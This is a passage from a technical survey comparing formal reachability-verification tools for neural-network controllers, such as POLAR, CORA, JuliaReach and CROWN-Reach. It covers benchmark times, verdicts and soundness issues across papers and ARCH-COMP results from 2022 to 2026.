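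The planner samples many sequences of actions. DiffReach computes a reachable set for each, and the planner penalises sequences whose sets touch an unsafe region. The planner can then improve the best sequence by gradient descent. For a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, it produced about ten plans per second, or five with gradient descent. In simulations with large disturbances, it succeeded more often than a planner without reachable sets, especially on the quadrotor.

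The guarantee applies to the learned model of the block's motion, which may differ from the real motion. Extending the guarantee to the real block would require a proven bound on the model's error. The test on the physical arm was a demonstration, with no measured success rate.

### What each method gives up

HITAB accounts for how the control input depends on the state within a step, because it maximises the plant and the network together. After the step it keeps only a rotated box, so it loses the link to the initial state and is subject to the wrapping effect. The tolerance limits only the error within each step. DiffReach keeps a linear link to the initial state throughout, but its remainder grows. For a quadrotor with a neural network controller, the median computed volume was 1.9 times the simulated one over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. Those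 figures leave out the 42 per cent of runs in which the set became infinite. Splitting the three orientation angles to give eight pieces reduced the longer-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the failures to 24 per cent.

On large sets, HITAB can reach any tolerance given enough time, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If the 120,000 pieces cover ten steps with 12 faces each, each face took about 1,000 pieces, or roughly three per dimension. At the same rate, a system with 12 state variables would need a million pieces per face. DiffReach handles many more dimensions but cannot guarantee a given accuracy, so it is better suited to small uncertainties and short horizons, such as those of a planner that restarts several times a second. HITAB took about 11 seconds per control step at the coarser tolerance, which is too slow for such a planner, although it does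 not yet run on a GPU.

HITAB requires an activation function whose second derivative is Lipschitz continuous, such as tanh, the sigmoid or softplus, so it cannot analyse ReLU networks. DiffReach uses CROWN, which needs only linear bounds on each activation, so it does not have this restriction on the controller. However, it has difficulty with plants whose equations change abruptly, for example when a robot makes or breaks contact with an object.

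In a July 2026 follow-up, *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) replace the plant with a time-varying linear model and bound the error on a GPU using the plant's second derivatives. For neural network plants, they use linear bounds from a network verifier, corrected with the local first derivatives. They computed robust control policies for systems with up to 168 state variables, at up to 67 policies per second.

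## Accuracy and run time when the tools are run side by side

Two papers compare several of these tools on a common set of controllers, and POLAR's developers wrote both. Huang and colleagues compared POLAR with Sherlock, ReachNN* and Verisig 2.0 in 2022, and Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools in 2023. The annual ARCH-COMP competition is more independent, because each tool's developers submit and tune their own entry. POLAR took part in 2022, but neither it nor POLAR-Express entered in 2025 or 2026.

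### POLAR against Sherlock, ReachNN* and Verisig 2.0

Huang and colleagues used 28 controllers, including the 24 from the ReachNN experiments. The other four control the adaptive cruise control system, a quadrotor with six states, another with 12, and a rotating rigid body with six states (attitude control). POLAR, Sherlock and Verisig 2.0 each ran on one core of a 2.2 GHz processor, while ReachNN* also used a graphics card. The table gives times in seconds for nine of the controllers. A dash means the tool cannot handle that type of controller.

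| Benchmark | POLAR | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN* | Sherlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 2, sigmoid | 10 | 11 | 12 | – |
| Plant 5, ReLU | 5 | – | 117 | 15 |
| Plant 5, sigmoid | 25 | 280 | 41 | – |
| TORA, ReLU | 19 | – | 1,130 | 35 |
| TORA, ReLU and tanh | 20 | – | 1,413 | – |
| Cruise control, tanh | 312 | 5,045 | unknown | – |
| Quadrotor, 6 states, tanh | 61 | 1,065 | – | – |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 194 | unknown | – | – |
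| Quadrotor, 12 states, sigmoid | 1,271 | unknown | – | – |

POLAR returned a result for all 28 controllers, and no other tool completed either of the last two. On the 12-state quadrotor, POLAR finished 50 control steps in 21 minutes. (Another version of the paper gives 1,533 seconds for this run.) Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three steps, and at the fourth step its remainders for the controller's outputs reached 10¹⁵. ReachNN* could not handle the quadrotors or the rigid body because it accepts only controllers with a single output.

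Huang and colleagues report an average eightfold speed-up over the next-fastest tool. That average includes a 71-fold speed-up on the TORA controller that mixes ReLU and tanh, where ReachNN* was the only competing tool. The 71-fold figure compares run times from two different computers, because ReachNN* ran out of memory on the test machine and Huang's team timed it on another with 128 GB. The median speed-up is only about 3.6-fold across the 24 controllers that at least one competing tool could analyse.

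### Joining a network verifier to a plant solver

The 2023 comparison added several tools that handle the network and the plant with separate methods. The simplest is a baseline that Wang and colleagues built. It uses α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes tight linear bounds on a network, to find the range of the control input, and passes that range to Flow*.

A tight bound on the network does not guarantee a tight result for the whole loop. In the toy system with u = −0.5x, the range [−0.5, 0.5] is exact, yet the computed set grows by half at every step. The error compounds because a larger set of states gives the verifier a larger input box at the next step, where its bounds are looser. Flow* also takes longer on larger sets. On plant 1's sigmoid controller, the combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* ran for 507 seconds without producing a proof, although α,β-CROWN is fast on its own.

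CROWN-Reach avoids much of this loss by keeping the linear bounds as functions of the state. On attitude control, the range combination stopped without a proof after 583 seconds, while Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach proved the competition's version, with the same starting box, in 3.2 seconds. The tools ran on different computers, but a faster computer would not have tightened the range combination's sets.

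JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between them at every control step. A zonotope is the image of a box under a linear map, so it can represent linear relationships between variables but not curved ones. For example, the points (α, α²), with α in [−1, 1], form a parabola, which a Taylor model of degree 2 represents exactly. The tightest zonotope around this curve is a rectangle two units wide and one unit high. In the 2026 competition, however, JuliaReach's developers kept only linear terms in the state variables, so the conversion could lose little curvature.

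CORA needs no such conversion because it uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. It simulates random trajectories to look for a violation before attempting a proof. The user can vary the approximation from layer to layer. For the 12-state quadrotor in the 2022 competition, CORA's developers approximated the activations with quadratics in the first nonlinear layer and with straight lines in the later ones (Manzanas Lopez, 2022).

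The other two range methods are NNV and RINO. NNV analyses the network itself and uses CORA's algorithms for nonlinear plants. RINO encloses the plant's solutions in polynomials in time with interval coefficients, so the starting state is not a variable in them.

### POLAR-Express against six tools

Wang and colleagues tuned every tool for each benchmark to try to get sets of similar size, so that only the times would differ. Where a tool failed, they reported the best setting they could find. The table gives times in seconds for five benchmarks, with POLAR-Express running on 12 threads. "Unknown" means that the sets were too large to settle the question, or that the tool stopped early.

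| Benchmark | POLAR-Express | CORA | JuliaReach | RINO | Verisig 2.0 | α,β-CROWN + Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1, sigmoid | 0.9 | 6.7 | 16.9 | 1.0 | 26.6 | unknown (507) |
| Cruise control | 2.8 | 3.7 | unknown (30) | 10.1 | 1,980 | unknown (1,806) |
| Spacecraft docking | 45.5 | 33.5 | 37.3 | crashed | unknown (3,331) | unknown (3,120) |
| Attitude control | 8.6 | 1.9 | 19.9 | 121 | unknown (1,272) | unknown (583) |
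| Quadrotor, 12 states | 529 | invalid sets (2,219) | unknown (61) | crashed | unknown (17,940) | unknown (370) |

POLAR-Express settled all 29 tasks in the paper's main table, meaning it proved either that the system reaches its target or that it does not. CORA settled 25 and JuliaReach 18. Verisig 2.0 and RINO cannot handle ReLU controllers. Of the 17 other tasks, Verisig 2.0 settled 13 and RINO 12. The α,β-CROWN combination settled two tasks, and NNV settled none.

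POLAR-Express settled the most tasks and was the only tool to complete the 12-state quadrotor with valid sets. It was not always the fastest, though Wang and colleagues write that it outperforms all existing tools. In their own tests, CORA was more than four times as fast as POLAR-Express on attitude control, and also faster on spacecraft docking and on plant 3's sigmoid and tanh controllers. JuliaReach was also faster than POLAR-Express on docking, and RINO was faster on a few of the small systems.

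### How far to trust the timings

POLAR-Express on one thread is identical to POLAR for networks without ReLU neurons. The 2023 paper and the extended version of the 2022 paper also describe the same machine, a six-core 2.2 GHz Intel i7 with 16 GB of memory. The single-core times should therefore be similar, but most of them differ widely.

| Benchmark | POLAR, 2022 (s) | POLAR-Express, 2023, one thread (s) | Ratio |
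|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1, sigmoid | 23 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Plant 5, sigmoid | 25 | 3.7 | 7 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 30 | 0.75 | 40 |
| Cruise control | 312 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Attitude control | 194 | 10.6 | 18 |
| Quadrotor, 12 states | 1,271 | 1,007 | 1.3 |

Wang and colleagues do not explain the change, but the most likely cause is a change in POLAR's settings, since they tuned each tool separately for every benchmark. On cruise control, POLAR's own run time changed by a factor of 69. The gap between POLAR and Verisig 2.0 on that benchmark was a factor of 16 in 2022 and a factor of 720 in 2023, when both tools used several threads. A speed-up of ten or twenty times in these tables may therefore be due to the settings as much as the method.

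Verisig 2.0's time on cruise control looks doubtful for another reason. Huang's team measured 5,045 seconds, 3.3 times the 1,512 seconds that the tool's developers reported on one core. On the other benchmarks in both papers, Huang's times for Verisig 2.0 are usually only 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as the developers', which a slower computer could explain. At the usual ratio, Verisig 2.0 would have needed roughly 2,200 seconds on cruise control, and POLAR would have been about seven times as fast instead of 16.

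JuliaReach's times in the 2023 table are hardly comparable with those of the other tools. By default, JuliaReach runs each analysis twice and reports only the second run's time. Wang and colleagues reported the first run's time because they thought the second run probably benefits from cached results. But the first run also includes compilation, since Julia compiles each function when a program first calls it. All 24 times on the ReachNN controllers fall between 16 and 21 seconds, although the networks and plants differ considerably, which suggests a large fixed overhead. Wang and colleagues attributed the similarity to memory allocation. They list 19.5 seconds for TORA's sigmoid controller, while the JuliaReach developers' own entry in the 2026 competition took 0.15 seconds.

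The competition times probably exclude compilation, since some of JuliaReach's are under a millisecond. Excluding it is reasonable for someone who analyses many systems in one session, because compilation happens only once. For a single small system, the time including compilation is closer to what the user would experience.

Wang and colleagues also seem to have underestimated NNV. They report that it failed after 6 seconds on TORA's controller with ReLU and tanh. In the 2022 competition, NNV's developers had already proved the property for that controller by splitting the initial set into 768 boxes, which took 77 minutes. By 2025 they needed about one minute, according to Manzanas Lopez (2025).

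The 2022 competition provides a check on Wang's run times for CORA and POLAR, because each group tuned its own tool. On attitude control, POLAR's developers reported 10.5 seconds, and Wang's team later measured 10.6 on one thread. CORA's developers reported 1.6 seconds, and Wang's team measured 1.9. CORA was therefore faster on this benchmark whether the developers or Wang's team chose the settings.

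### CORA's soundness problem

The entry "invalid sets" for CORA means that Wang and colleagues found simulated trajectories outside the sets that CORA had computed for the 12-state quadrotor. This is more serious than a slow run because a proof based on those sets would not be valid.

They also report a different kind of problem on plant 5, where both CORA's simulated trajectories and its sets differed from the other tools'. Simulations do not use the set computation, so the more likely explanation is that CORA was working with a different model, for example because of a mistake in converting the controller or the plant.

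CORA's developers submitted their own quadrotor results to the competition in 2022, 2025 and 2026. Each time they reported that CORA verified the quadrotor, and they plotted simulations with the computed sets. These results make a lasting fault in CORA less likely, but they don't show whether the 2023 failure came from a bug in that version or from how Wang's team set up the problem.

The published verdicts also disagree in places. In 2019, ReachNN and the first Verisig reported proofs that plant 4 reaches its goal set with the sigmoid controller. In the 2023 table, six tools, including Verisig 2.0, report that it does not. Either the goal set or the controller must have changed between the papers, or the earlier proofs were wrong. The 2022 paper's table gives a time for every settled task but doesn't distinguish proofs from disproofs, so it can't resolve the disagreement.

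### The competition in 2025 and 2026

Five tools entered the neural-network category of ARCH-COMP in 2025: CORA, CROWN-Reach, *immrax*, JuliaReach and NNV. All but NNV returned in 2026. The competition used the same 12 benchmarks and the same server, with a 64-core AMD processor, in both years. The verdicts hardly changed. The table gives the 2026 times in seconds for most of the benchmarks on which at least one tool found a proof.

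| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| Car | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor, 12 states | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | not proved |
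| Robot navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |

Several benchmarks come in more than one version, so there are 23 tasks in all. CROWN-Reach settled 21 of them, CORA 20, and JuliaReach 15. These totals include tasks where the controller violates its specification. The tools usually found the violation within seconds by following a single trajectory.

None of the three tools is fastest on every task. JuliaReach is very quick when it can treat the initial set as one piece, as on cruise control and TORA's sigmoid controller. It slows down when it has to split the set, because it analyses the pieces one after another. On the double pendulum, it needed 72 pieces and almost 14 minutes. CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces for the same task but analysed them in parallel and finished in about a minute.

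On the quadrotor, that order is reversed. CORA proved the property in 33 seconds without splitting the initial box. CROWN-Reach had to split the box into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, and JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers made the box 100 times narrower in each direction. Six of the 12 variables start with some uncertainty, so splitting quickly increases the run time, and a tool that stays accurate on the whole box has a large advantage.

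In 2022, CORA took 3,942 seconds on this benchmark and POLAR took 647. The competition adopted a common server only in 2023, so some of CORA's 120-fold speedup may come from the hardware. POLAR-Express's best published time is the 529 seconds from 2023, on a much smaller machine. Comparing the tools directly would require running both on the same computer, but the claim that only POLAR-Express can handle this quadrotor is out of date.

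POLAR was slow on one 2022 benchmark, TORA's ReLU controller, which has three layers of 100 neurons and an initial box 0.1 wide. It needed Taylor models of degree 7, had to split the box into 36 pieces, and took 502 seconds. CORA proved the same property that year in 11 seconds without splitting the box. On TORA's two smaller controllers, whose initial boxes are 0.02 to 0.03 wide, POLAR took less than half a second and CORA took 11 to 12 seconds.

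The controller can matter more than the tool. The standard and robust navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

JuliaReach improved most between 2025 and 2026, after its developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries. Its run time fell from 232 seconds to 66 on TORA's ReLU controller and from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum, but rose from 5.7 seconds to 7.2 on attitude control.

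*immrax* had the shortest reported times on some benchmarks, such as 0.04 seconds on TORA's sigmoid controller, but it solved a different problem. It models the controller as updating its output continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each output constant until the next control step. On the single pendulum, continuous updates make a trajectory from one corner of the initial set enter the safe range too late, so *immrax* reported a violation where the other tools proved the property. Its result for attitude control is unclear because the 2026 report lists a violation in the table and a proof in the text.

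Two benchmarks remained unsolved in 2026. One is a cart with a pole, which the controller must balance to within 0.001 of the target after eight seconds. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis covers 500 control steps, over which errors can build up. CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each direction.

The other is spacecraft docking, which looks solved in the 2023 table but is harder in the competition. Wang and colleagues started the craft from a square two metres wide with a fixed velocity. In the competition, the square is 36 metres wide, each velocity component can vary by 0.28 metres per second in either direction, and the controller has layers of 256 neurons instead of 64. CORA's sets grew out of control over the 40 seconds. JuliaReach proved the property only after its developers halved the range of velocities.
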